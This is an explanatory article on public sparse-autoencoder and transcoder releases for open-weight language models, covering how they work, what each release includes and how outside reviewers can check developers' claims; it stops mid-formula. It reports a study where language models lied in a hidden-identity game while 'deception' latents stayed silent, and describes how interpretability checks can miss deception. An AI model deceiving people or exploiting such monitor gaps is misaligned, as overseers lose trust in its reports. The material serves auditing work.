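# Publicly released sparse autoencoders and transcoders: what outside reviewers can check

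## Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and the parts of a release

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders are small neural networks that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. That activity consists of long lists of numbers that individually mean little to a person. An SAE or transcoder represents each list with a few active units out of many thousands, and researchers hope that a person can inspect a unit and work out what it responds to.

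Companies and academic groups publish these networks in large sets for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) released 256 dictionaries for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covered the Gemma 3 family. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind (2025) hopes that researchers will use the newest set to "better audit and debug AI agents", but also mentions that the team has deprioritised fundamental research on such tools. An audit is useful only if a reviewer, meaning anyone outside the developer who tests the developer's claims about its model, could catch a false claim with the available material.

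### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the running vector. Researchers call this vector the residual stream because every block reads from it and writes to it (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*).

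An activation is the vector the model produces at one such point for one token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a residual stream activation has 4,096 entries.

Interpreting a model one neuron (a unit inside an MLP block) at a time works badly because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) calls this polysemanticity and describes one suspected cause, superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons.

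Superposition can work only if few concepts are present at once. A model with 512 neurons can fit thousands of directions that overlap slightly, and the overlap does little harm while most of them are inactive. With more directions than neurons, infinitely many combinations could add up to the same activation, but assuming that only a few directions are active narrows the choice. Researchers therefore look for a decomposition that is sparse (few directions active at a time) and overcomplete (more directions than the activation has entries).

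Bricken and colleagues tried to train a language model whose neurons were readable from the start, and they explain why this failed with an example. A model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and faces four equally common situations, each calling for a different next word. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts that word perfectly and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires in two situations, the model always guesses between two words, and its loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The ambiguous neuron gives the lower loss, so training favours it. Researchers therefore leave the model as it is and train a second network on its activations. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether a model is really composed of such directions or whether the directions are only a convenient description, and much of what a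 reviewer can conclude depends on the answer.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE takes an activation x, turns it into a list of strengths f(x), and rebuilds the activation from the list:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

If x has n entries, f(x) has M entries, with M much larger than n. Each of the M units has a row in the encoder matrix W_enc, which determines how strongly the unit responds to x, and a column in the decoder matrix W_dec, which is the direction the unit contributes to the rebuilt activation x̂. The vectors b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets. The function σ sets most of the M strengths to zero.

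The dictionary is the whole set of these weights, including the list of directions. A latent is one of the M units, and it is active on a token when its entry in f(x) is above zero. L0 is the average number of active latents per token. The 256 Llama Scope dictionaries have about 32,000 or 128,000 latents each, and He and colleagues trained them to have an L0 of about 50.

Training pulls in two directions at once. The usual loss is

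L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, S is a penalty on using many latents, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. Early SAEs used the L1 penalty, the sum of all strengths. It punishes a latent for being strong as well as for being active, so the SAE learns to report strengths that are too low, an effect known as shrinkage. An SAE can also cheat this penalty: halve every strength, double every decoder column, and the penalty falls by half while the reconstruction stays the same. Developers commonly block the trick by holding each column at length one. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, penalise the count of active latents directly.

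Nearly all published SAEs use one of three functions for σ. Researchers call σ an "activation function", a term unrelated to "activation" in the sense above.

- ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values alone.
- TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so that the developer fixes the number of active latents in advance and needs no penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, brought it to language models at OpenAI.
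- JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, sets everything below the threshold to zero and leaves everything above it unchanged. Training learns the thresholds along with the other weights, so they belong to the dictionary, and nobody can run a JumpReLU dictionary properly without them.

The choice of activation function affects what it means for a latent to be inactive. In a TopK dictionary, a latent may be inactive on a token only because k other latents were stronger there. He and colleagues give this as a reason for converting their TopK dictionaries to JumpReLU form after training, so that each latent has a fixed threshold that doesn't depend on the others.

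Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" for the learned unit and "feature" for a concept that the language model is hypothesized to represent. Many papers, including *Llama Scope*, use "feature" for both. Anyone with the released file can confirm that a latent exists, but the claim that it corresponds to a feature such as deception is about the language model and may be wrong.

### A dictionary small enough to work by hand

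Suppose the activation is x = (3, 4) and the dictionary has three latents with decoder columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder rows equal the decoder columns, b_dec is zero, and b_enc is (−4, −5, −1).

The encoder multiplies x by each row, which gives 3, 4 and 5 (the last is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4). Adding the offsets gives −1, −1 and 4. ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, so f(x) = (0, 0, 4) and only the third latent is active. The decoder returns 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2). The error is (0.6, 0.8), and its squared length is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

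That error comes entirely from the offsets. The first two latents need negative offsets to stay off, and the third latent's offset lowers its strength from the exact value of 5 to 4. If we replace ReLU with JumpReLU, set all offsets to zero and give every latent a threshold of 4.5, the values 3, 4 and 5 become 0, 0 and 5, and the reconstruction is (3, 4), with no error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a similar toy case to show the advantage of JumpReLU, though real activations never give such clean results.

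The two dictionaries can also differ on whether a latent fires for the same model activation. For the activation (3, 2), the third row gives 3.4. The ReLU version subtracts 1, so the latent is active at 2.4. In the JumpReLU version, 3.4 is below the threshold, so the latent is inactive.

### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same encoder, the same kind of σ and the same form of decoder. Its target differs. An SAE learns to rebuild the activation that it receives, whereas a transcoder receives the input of an MLP block and learns to predict that block's output:

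L = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model, while a transcoder is a sparse approximation of one of the model's computations. Transcoders appeal to researchers because their weights show how latents in one layer feed into latents in another.

In the same example, suppose that the MLP block turns (3, 4) into (−1, 2), and that a transcoder has the same ReLU encoder as above, but its third decoder column is (−0.3, 0.4). The third latent again has an activation of 4, the prediction is (−1.2, 1.6), and the squared error is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. A reviewer who mistook this transcoder for an SAE would compare the prediction with the input (3, 4), get a squared error of 23.4 and conclude that the dictionary was useless.

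Transcoders usually take the MLP input after the normalisation step that precedes the block, as in *Gemma Scope*, *Llama Scope*, and the transcoders of 163,840 latents that *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses. McDougall and colleagues also train skip transcoders, which add a linear term W_skip x to the prediction. This term handles the part of the block's work that is close to linear, so the latents need only account for the rest.

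### What a release can contain

A dictionary file alone is of limited use. The table lists the parts of a full release and what a reviewer loses when one is missing.

| Part | What it is | What a reviewer cannot check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The language model itself | How any latent responds to a text of the reviewer's own choosing |
| Dictionary weights | Encoder, decoder, offsets and thresholds | Whether the latent really produces the strengths that the developer reports |
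| Layer and site | The exact point in the model that the dictionary reads, and for a transcoder the point that it predicts | Whether the reviewer and the developer are measuring the same thing |
| Scaling conventions | Any resizing or shifting of activations before the encoder | Whether a latent is silent or has merely received input of the wrong size |
| Training text | The documents that supplied the activations | Whether the dictionary ever met material like that in the test at hand |
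| Training code | The recipe and its settings | Whether a second training run would find the same latent again |
| Score tables | The developer's figures for sparsity and reconstruction | Whether the developer measured its dictionary correctly |
| Feature dashboards | A page on each latent, with texts that activate it, how often it fires and the words it promotes | Which examples stand behind an interpretation |
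| Labels | A short description of each latent | What exactly the developer claims that the latent stands for |

Confusion over an SAE's layer or site causes mistakes. Gemma Scope has SAEs at three points in a layer: the outputs of the attention heads before the final linear step, the MLP output after normalisation, and the residual stream after the MLP block. Lieberum and colleagues count layers from zero, so their layer 20 is the twenty-first. A reviewer who reads the MLP output before normalisation, or who is one layer off, will still get numbers, but they will be wrong.

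Scaling errors are worse because they are harder to notice. Activations differ in size by orders of magnitude between layers, so developers resize them for training. Lieberum and colleagues divide by a constant, then fold it into the finished weights so that users can feed in raw activations. After training, He and colleagues also rescale their weights. Gao and colleagues subtract each activation's average and scale the result to length one before encoding it, and users have to repeat that step. For the Gemma Scope transcoders, users must load the language model with some of its normalisation weights merged into neighbouring matrices, and Lieberum and colleagues print the code that does it. In the JumpReLU example above, someone who wrongly halves the activation (3, 4) gets 2.5 from the third row instead of 5. Because 2.5 is below the threshold of 4.5, they could honestly report that the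 latent is silent when it is active.

Some releases include the items in the last rows of the table but not those in the first. Gao and colleagues published the autoencoders they trained on GPT-2 small, but only a visualizer for their 16-million-latent autoencoder on the much larger GPT-4. Readers can browse examples that activate the GPT-4 latents but cannot run a new sentence through them.

### A claim to test

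Suppose a developer publishes a safety report on a chat model, together with an SAE for the residual stream at one layer. The report states that latent 8,041 tracks deception and that it did not activate during a safety test of several hundred conversations. Most readers will infer that the model did not deceive anyone in the test.

Each of the three statements can be false on its own. The latent may respond to text about deception, such as crime novels and fraud trials, but not to the model's own lies. It may be inactive because it was read at the wrong site, the activations were scaled incorrectly, the threshold was too high or the conversations were conveniently selected. Even if the first two statements are true, the third can be false, because the model may deceive in a way that this dictionary captures with other latents or misses.

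*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case. The experiment placed language models in a hidden-identity game at the point where the other players demand to know the model's allegiance and lying gives it the best chance of winning. All 38 models lied at least once. During such lies, Gemma Scope latents with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most cases, and only a latent labelled for secrecy in interactions fired reliably. The paper calls its work preliminary, with between 2 and 30 runs per model, and its results don't show whether the labels were bad or the dictionary lacked the right latent. The distinction hardly matters for the running case, because either way a latent labelled "deception" can stay inactive while the model lies.

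DeLeeuw and colleagues also report a more hopeful result from a second set-up with 149 prompts about insider trading. The combined activity of SAE latents, without using labels, separated the responses in which a Llama model made the illegal trade from those in which it refused. But the latents that separated them best had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Quantity fields in structured data", so the separation may reflect the wording of the prompts as much as any decision to break the law.

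To check the developer's second statement, a reviewer needs the conversations from the safety test, which are not listed in the table. Without them, a reviewer who has all nine parts can investigate what latent 8,041 responds to, but can't verify the developer's claim that it did not activate during the test.

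## What the main public releases include and leave out

To test a claim about a specific latent, a reviewer needs a dictionary for the right model and layer, and preferably the text and code used to train it. Google DeepMind's two suites cover the most layers and sites, but Google has not released most of the text used to train them. The academic suite for Llama uses public text and includes training code, but covers only one model. Smaller releases cover much larger models, usually at one layer each.

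### Models, layers and widths

Gemma Scope (Lieberum et al.) includes SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It also includes residual stream SAEs for three layers of the 27B model and one set of transcoders for the 2B model. The main release has 400-odd SAEs with more than 30 million latents in total, many of which probably overlap. Gemma Scope also provides several versions with different L0 for each layer and site, which brings the total to over 2,000 SAEs.

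Dictionary widths range from about 16,000 latents to about a million. The million-latent SAEs cover only the residual stream, at three layers each of the smaller 2B and 9B models. At one middle layer of each (12 in the 2B model, 20 in the 9B), the release has an SAE at every doubling of width in that range, so a reviewer can check whether one latent in a narrow dictionary splits into several more specific ones in a wider dictionary.

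A latent's number identifies it only within one dictionary. Every Gemma Scope dictionary has at least 16,384 latents, so all 2,000 files contain a latent 8,041, and there is no reason to expect any two of these latents to be related. If a developer makes a claim about "latent 8,041", reviewers can look up the latent only if the developer also gives the model, layer, site, width and sparsity setting.

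Llama Scope is more regular, with 256 dictionaries covering every combination of 32 layers, four types (SAEs at the same three sites, and a transcoder) and two widths. Meta published the underlying model, but He and colleagues, at Fudan University and two Shanghai research institutes, trained the dictionaries. Meta has therefore made no claim about what any latent represents, and a mistake in a dictionary is not evidence about Meta's honesty.

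Gemma Scope 2 is much larger. It covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version (trained further to follow requests and hold a conversation). For every layer and site, Google DeepMind provides two widths, about 16,000 and 262,000 latents, and two sparsity levels. The transcoders come both with and without the linear skip term. In total, each layer of each model has 12 SAEs and 8 transcoders. At four layers of each model, spaced from 25% to 85% of the way through, the release also includes more options, such as residual stream SAEs with a million latents and, for one combination of width and sparsity, repeat runs from other random seeds.

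The suite also has dictionaries that span layers. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on the joined activations of several layers, and each model has crosscoders for the same four layers. A cross-layer transcoder reads the input of every MLP block, and each of its latents can contribute to the output of its own block and all later ones. Only the 270M and 1B models have cross-layer transcoders, because the decoder needs separate weights for every pairing of a layer with itself or a later layer. There are 55 such pairs in a 10-layer model and 1,830 in a 60-layer model.

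Reviewers should check the documentation of even a careful release. Gemma Scope 2 labels the sparsity of its dictionaries in words. Google DeepMind's post defines the top band as an L0 of 90 to 150, but the model card (the description page that accompanies the files) by McDougall and colleagues defines it as 60 to 150. Each SAE's configuration file gives its exact L0, which reviewers should use instead.

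The main suite of 2026 is *Qwen-Scope*, from Alibaba's Qwen Team. It has 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with one SAE per layer in each group, or 544 in total. Two of the models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on any given token, and for these the team also trained dictionaries 64 times as wide as the activation. Every SAE reads the residual stream, so a reviewer can see what the model represents after a given layer but can't tell whether the attention block or the MLP block put it there.

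Fewer dictionaries are available when the claim is about a chat model, as in the running example. Gemma Scope has instruction-tuned SAEs only for the 9B model, at three layers of the residual stream. Llama Scope uses the base model throughout, and in Qwen-Scope only the 27B dictionaries come from an instruction-tuned model. Gemma Scope 2, by contrast, has a chat counterpart for every base dictionary. McDougall and colleagues made these by continuing to train the base dictionaries on conversations, and they report that earlier work at DeepMind found most latents survive such a transfer. Reviewers can therefore often run a base dictionary on the chat version of the same model. But if the deception latent then doesn't activate, the change of model is another possible reason.

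### Confusion over which model a suite describes

Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3, a family of smaller models whose weights were already public. It has no dictionaries for Gemini 3, Google's closed model. InfoQ's *Google Releases Gemma Scope 2 to Deepen Understanding of LLM Behavior* (January 2026) opened by describing the suite as tools for interpreting "Gemini 3 models", though a later paragraph correctly refers to Gemma 3. A reader who stopped after the first sentence would wrongly believe that outsiders can now look inside a leading commercial system.

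Google's own pages contain similar slips. An example in the model card for the instruction-tuned 4B dictionaries describes one of its folders as holding SAEs for the base 270M model. The announcement post first attributes its example latents to the 27B chat model, then later attributes the same screenshots to the 270M chat model. The 27B attribution must be right, since several of the examples come from layer 53 and the 270M model has far fewer layers.

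Some of these mix-ups are harmless because they produce an error message. Models of different sizes have activations of different lengths, so a dictionary for the 4B model can't run on an activation from the 270M model. But the base and chat versions of one size have activations of the same length, so a reviewer who loads the wrong version gets plausible numbers and no error message.

### What a suite costs to build

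Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth of the compute it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. They saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, which would take almost six years to download at one gigabit per second.

An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 entries, which take up about 14 kilobytes per token at four bytes each. Most of the SAEs were trained on eight billion tokens, so storing the activations for one site at one layer takes roughly 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues put the total for all sites and layers of the 2B and 9B models at about 17 pebibytes. The alternative was to run the language model over the text again for every training run. They estimate that storing the activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once.

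For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data, nearly five times as much as for the original Gemma Scope, and trained more than a trillion dictionary parameters. Very few organisations outside the large AI companies could do this, and no reviewer is likely to do it to check one safety report.

Training a single dictionary takes far less compute. Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch of 4,096 activations for an SAE with 131,000 latents in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. Eight billion tokens make about two million batches, so training at that speed takes about a day. Loading the data is harder, because the disks have to supply more than a gibibyte of activations per second. A university group could train a dictionary for one layer, especially on less text.

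*Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, which one developer published in September 2026, has an SAE for each of that model's 64 layers. Each SAE was trained on 110 million tokens of code, about a seventieth of the usual amount in Gemma Scope. The developer made the suite to help train a small model that speeds up text generation, and reports that the main version reconstructs the model's reasoning text less well than an earlier checkpoint trained on only 50 million tokens. Because the training text was all code, a latent that stayed inactive throughout a conversation about money would be weak evidence of anything.

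Reviewers rely on published suites for work that needs every layer because training that many dictionaries is expensive, but a reviewer who only needs one layer may be able to train their own. If the goal is to check a developer's claim about a particular latent, however, a new dictionary will have a different list of latents and may contain no match. It could still turn up valuable evidence of deception, but only the developer's own file can show whether latent 8,041 behaves as the developer says.

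The contents of published suites also determine which questions outsiders can investigate. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* studies whether language models plan ahead, for instance by choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming. With transcoders that Hanna and colleagues published in 2025 for the Qwen-3 models from 0.6B to 14B, the study could trace which latents pushed a model towards "an" and switch them off to see whether the choice changed. The set had no transcoders for the 32B model, so the study could examine only that model's answers.

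### Releases for older and larger models

OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders* (2024) is a code repository with SAEs for GPT-2 small and a viewer for their latents. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts feature dashboards, also has pages for these SAEs, including an SAE with 131,072 latents for the output of the model's first MLP block. GPT-2 small runs on a laptop, so a student can repeat almost any check on it. The model dates from 2019 and doesn't need a safety audit, so this release is mainly useful for learning and testing methods.

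EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that builds open models, has a *Sparse Autoencoders* collection that includes SAEs for Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, two very small models of its own. It also includes SAEs and skip transcoders for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. Li (2026) used several of the Pythia dictionaries in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* and gives their settings. Those for Pythia-70M have 32,768 latents, of which 16 can be active on a token, and were trained on 8.2 billion tokens. For another EleutherAI release, on a version of Pythia-70M whose training text had its duplicates removed, Li lists the amount of training as "none stated", a basic fact that an outsider can't recover from the weights.

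Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, has released an SAE for the largest model covered by the main releases. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) introduced this SAE, which users could at first query through Goodfire's API but not download. Goodfire later released the files for its Llama SAEs, which cover layer 50 of the 70B model and layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Reviewers can use them to study a strong chat model, but only at one layer.

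Goodfire then turned to DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*. The *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* release contains one SAE for general reasoning and one for mathematics. The configuration file for the mathematics SAE lists an input of 7,168 entries, an expansion factor of 4 and 128 active latents, so the dictionary has 28,672 latents. The expansion factor is a quarter of that of Qwen-Scope's narrowest dictionaries.

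DeepSeek has published R1's weights, so a reviewer with enough hardware can check everything about Goodfire's SAEs for the model. Few people can run a model that large, so Goodfire also uploaded databases of the texts that activate each latent most strongly. A reviewer who relies on these databases is in much the same position as someone using OpenAI's viewer for GPT-4, who can read example texts but can't run the model.

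### Private training text

Gemma Scope doesn't include the text used to train and evaluate its SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues trained nearly all of the SAEs on text from the same distribution as the pretraining data of Gemma 1, the previous generation of the model, and Google doesn't publish that data. They also evaluated the SAEs on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens from this distribution, about 2.1 million tokens. Gemma Scope 2 does the same with Gemma 3's pretraining text. The Qwen Team describes its source only as "in-house pretraining data".

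The most direct consequence is that outsiders cannot recompute the published scores exactly. They can measure the same dictionaries on other text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for 44 released SAEs, using 128-token pieces of WikiText-103, a public collection of Wikipedia articles. If the result is worse than the developer's, the cause could be the text, the shorter pieces or a mistake by either side. It would also be very hard to detect that a developer had picked unusually easy text for its score table. There is no sign that Google did this, but reviewers cannot rule it out from the release.

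Private training text also weakens any conclusion drawn from a missing latent. A dictionary has a limited number of latents, and training uses them for whatever helps to reconstruct the activations from its text. If that text contained few conversations in which a chatbot misleads someone, there may be no latent for that behavior. A reviewer who knew what the text was could search it for such conversations, but this isn't possible with Gemma Scope because its training text is private.

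He et al. instead trained their dictionaries on SlimPajama, a public corpus. They sampled its web pages, code, books, scientific papers and question-and-answer posts in the corpus's own proportions, cut each document off at 1,024 tokens, and scored the dictionaries on 50 million further tokens from the same source. A reviewer may not get exactly the same documents, but a new sample drawn the same way should give nearly the same scores, so a large gap would need an explanation.

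To train the chat dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had the Gemma models write the responses. Anyone with the models can produce similar conversations. But the chat dictionaries started from the base dictionaries, so most of what they learned still comes from private text.

Publicly available training text may also be a poor match for the model. EleutherAI's model card for the small DeepSeek model links to a training set drawn from FineWeb-Edu, a public selection of educational web pages. But the model was made to write long chains of reasoning, and a dictionary trained on web pages may have had few examples of these. Reviewers can at least notice the mismatch because the text is public.

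The SAEs in *olmo 3 7b think saes*, an independent release for a reasoning model built by the Allen Institute for AI, avoid most of these problems. They were trained on a public sample of the Dolma corpus and public instruction-following text, and the code for collecting the activations and training the SAEs is also public. The card explains how its layer numbers map onto the model's. The release covers far less than Google's suites, but a reviewer could trace nearly every step of how the SAEs were made.

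### Missing latents and licence terms

A publisher can remove latents from a dictionary before releasing it. McGrath and colleagues removed about 30% of the latents from their SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and about 3.5% from their SAE for Llama 3.3 70B. They wanted to withhold harmful latents, which mostly concerned graphic descriptions of crimes. Both figures also include dead latents, which never activate, so they don't show how many working latents were removed. Goodfire offered the complete dictionaries to safety researchers on request.

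These figures describe the version behind Goodfire's API, and a reviewer who downloads the files should check whether the same latents were removed from them. Safety reviewers often look for the latents that a publisher would be inclined to remove. In the running example, a developer that had deleted every deception-related latent before the test could truthfully report that none fired.

Licences matter less often. Both Gemma Scope suites are under CC-BY-4.0, which lets anyone use and change the dictionaries as long as they give credit. The Gemma 2 models have their own custom licence, so a reviewer has to follow two sets of terms. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, EleutherAI's SAE for the small DeepSeek model and Goodfire's for R1 are under the MIT licence, which requires little more than keeping the copyright notice.

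Qwen-Scope is more restrictive. Qwen uses its own licence, and in the model card it also prohibits using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities". Violators automatically lose their authorisation, and Qwen reserves the final interpretation of the clause. Reviewers ordinarily interfere with the model when they check a latent, since the obvious test is to switch it off and see what changes. An academic is probably safe, but a journalist or a consultant working for a regulator might wonder whether the work counts as scientific research, and Alibaba, whose model is under review, would decide. It may never enforce the clause against a reviewer, but a cautious institution would ask its lawyers first.

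The table compares the releases. A dash marks a point to settle with the publisher before relying on the release.

| Release and who trained it | Model | Layers and sites | Latents per dictionary | Training text | Code | Dashboards | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (Google DeepMind) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; a few layers of 27B and of the 9B chat model | All layers at three sites; transcoders for 2B | 16K to 1M | Private | Tutorial | Neuronpedia | CC-BY-4.0 |
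| Llama Scope (Fudan University and partners) | Llama-3.1-8B, base | All layers at three sites, plus transcoders | 32K and 128K | Public | Training and analysis code | Tools for making them | — |
| Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind) | Gemma 3 from 270M to 27B, base and chat | All layers at three sites, plus transcoders; some dictionaries span layers | 16K to 1M | Private for base models; public prompts for chat | Tutorial | Neuronpedia | CC-BY-4.0 |
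| Qwen-Scope (Alibaba) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, one of them a chat model | All layers, residual stream | 32K to 128K | Private | Demo script | Neuronpedia | Custom, with limits on use |
| GPT-2 small SAEs (OpenAI) | GPT-2 small | MLP output, among others | 128K for the MLP output | — | Yes | Own viewer and Neuronpedia | MIT |
| EleutherAI's SAEs | Small Pythia models; a 1.5B DeepSeek model | Vary by model | 32K and 65K | Public for the DeepSeek model | Training library | — | MIT for the DeepSeek model |
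| Llama SAEs (Goodfire) | Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B, chat | One layer each | — | Public chat data | — | Interactive map for 70B | — |
| DeepSeek R1 SAEs (Goodfire) | DeepSeek R1, 671B | One layer | 28K for mathematics | — | Demo | Databases of top examples | MIT |
| Qwen-3 transcoders (Hanna and colleagues) | Qwen-3 from 0.6B to 14B | The MLP block of every layer | 164K | — | Analysis library | — | — |

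## Re-measuring reconstruction quality

Before using the developer's dictionary to check whether latent 8,041 stayed inactive, a reviewer has to make sure that the dictionary runs correctly. The obvious test is to reproduce the developer's scores. The main suites come with scores for sparsity and reconstruction, and a reviewer who gets nearly the same results has probably loaded the right model, read activations from the right site and scaled them correctly. A large gap may mean that the published scores are false, but the reviewer first has to rule out different text, different formulas and loading mistakes.

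### The steps and the three scores

The reviewer needs the language model, the dictionary and up to a few million tokens of text. The check goes like this:

1. Run the model on the text and record its loss, which measures how badly it predicts each next token. If the loss is unusually high at this point, something is wrong with the model or the text, because the dictionary isn't involved yet.
2. Save the activation x for every token at the site that the dictionary reads.
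3. Run the dictionary on each x to get the strengths f(x) and the reconstruction x̂.
4. Run the model on the same text again, this time with x̂ in place of x at that site, and record the new loss.
5. Drop the special tokens (markers for the start and end of a text, and for padding) and average over the rest.

If T tokens remain and x̄ is their average activation, the three scores are

L0 = (1/T) Σ_t (number of latents active on token t)

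FVU = Σ_t ‖x_t − x̂_t‖² / Σ_t ‖x_t − x̄‖²

loss increase = H* − H

where H is the model's ordinary loss and H* is its loss with the reconstructions in place. The loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means that the dictionary does no better than repeating the average activation every time. An FVU above 1 usually points to a loading error. For a transcoder, the output of the MLP block takes the place of x_t in the FVU formula, and the transcoder's prediction replaces that output when the model runs again.

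*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) automates these steps along with seven other kinds of test. Its core test splits OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, into pieces of 128 tokens, then measures the loss on 3,200 pieces and sparsity on 32,000. For an SAE with 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, the core test takes about nine minutes on an RTX 3090, a graphics card for home computers.

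FVU and loss increase can't be interpreted without L0. Karvonen and colleagues show this with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that describes data along a new set of axes. If each axis counts as a latent, the reconstruction is perfect. But nearly every axis is active on every token, so L0 is about as large as the number of entries in the activation, and the description is no shorter. L0 is also the quickest way to spot a problem. If the configuration file gives an L0 of 60 and the reviewer measures 400, the other scores aren't useful until the reviewer has found the reason.

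### Different formulas for explained variance

Many papers report explained variance, which normally means 1 − FVU. He and colleagues define it for Llama Scope as

explained variance = 1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

The Llama Scope formula divides the error by the squared length of the activation, whereas Lieberum and colleagues, in Gemma Scope, divide it by the variance around the average activation. The same dictionary can therefore get very different scores on the same text. Suppose that the activations have a mean squared length of 100 and a variance of 40, and that the dictionary leaves a mean squared error of 10. The Llama Scope formula gives 1 − 10/100 = 0.90. The Gemma Scope definition gives a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 10/40 = 0.25, so an explained variance of 0.75.

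The scores differ because the average activation has a squared length of 60 (100 minus 40). A useless dictionary whose latents never fire, and whose constant offset b_dec equals the average activation, would have an error of 40, so it would score 0.60 on the Llama Scope formula and 0 on the other. The two formulas give nearly the same score at sites where the average activation is close to zero.

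A reviewer can convert one into the other:

FVU = (1 − explained variance) × (mean squared length / variance)

In the example this gives 0.10 × 100/40 = 0.25. The reviewer can measure the mean squared length and the variance from the language model alone. He et al. also published their analysis code, so a reviewer can check whether it follows the printed equation.

A difference that's easier to miss is how the code combines tokens. The FVU formula above adds up the errors over all tokens and then divides once. Some code divides separately for each token and then averages the ratios, which gives more weight to tokens whose activations lie near the average. For example, if two tokens each have an error of 10 and their squared distances from the average activation are 100 and 20, dividing the sums gives an FVU of 20/120, or an explained variance of 0.83. Averaging the ratios 0.10 and 0.50 gives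 an FVU of 0.30, or an explained variance of 0.70.

Mixing the two formulas has caused at least one documented false alarm. Users reported that SAEBench and SAELens, a common library for running SAEs, averaged the ratios. One researcher compared SAEs from SAEBench with simple clustering, which describes each activation by the nearest of a fixed set of points and so has an L0 of about 1. Clustering seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance, which only SAEs with an L0 above 100 could match. The researcher withdrew the claim after finding that the clustering figure came from one formula and the SAE figures from code that used the other. Across a range of SAEs, the two versions were roughly proportional, but the ratio between them changed from one layer to the next. Either formula is therefore good enough for comparing dictionaries at one layer if used consistently, but mixing them can produce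 meaningless results.

Preprocessing has a similar effect. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) includes SAEs trained on whitened activations, which are transformed to vary equally in every direction. An FVU measured after whitening counts errors in low-variance directions as heavily as errors in high-variance ones, so it isn't comparable to an FVU measured on raw activations.

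### What a loss increase means

Inserting Llama Scope's wide SAE into the residual stream at layer 15 raises the base model's loss by 0.162. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it rises by about 18% (e^0.162 ≈ 1.18). Equivalently, the probability the model gives the correct next token falls by about 15% in geometric average.

Some papers report the loss increase in other units. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) used SAEBench's core test on its own dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and gives the increase as a percentage. If that is a percentage of the model's loss, an increase of 1.1% on a loss of 2.5 is about 0.03. A reader who mistook it for an increase of 1.1 would greatly overestimate how much the dictionary degrades the model.

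SAEBench reports a "loss recovered" score instead:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

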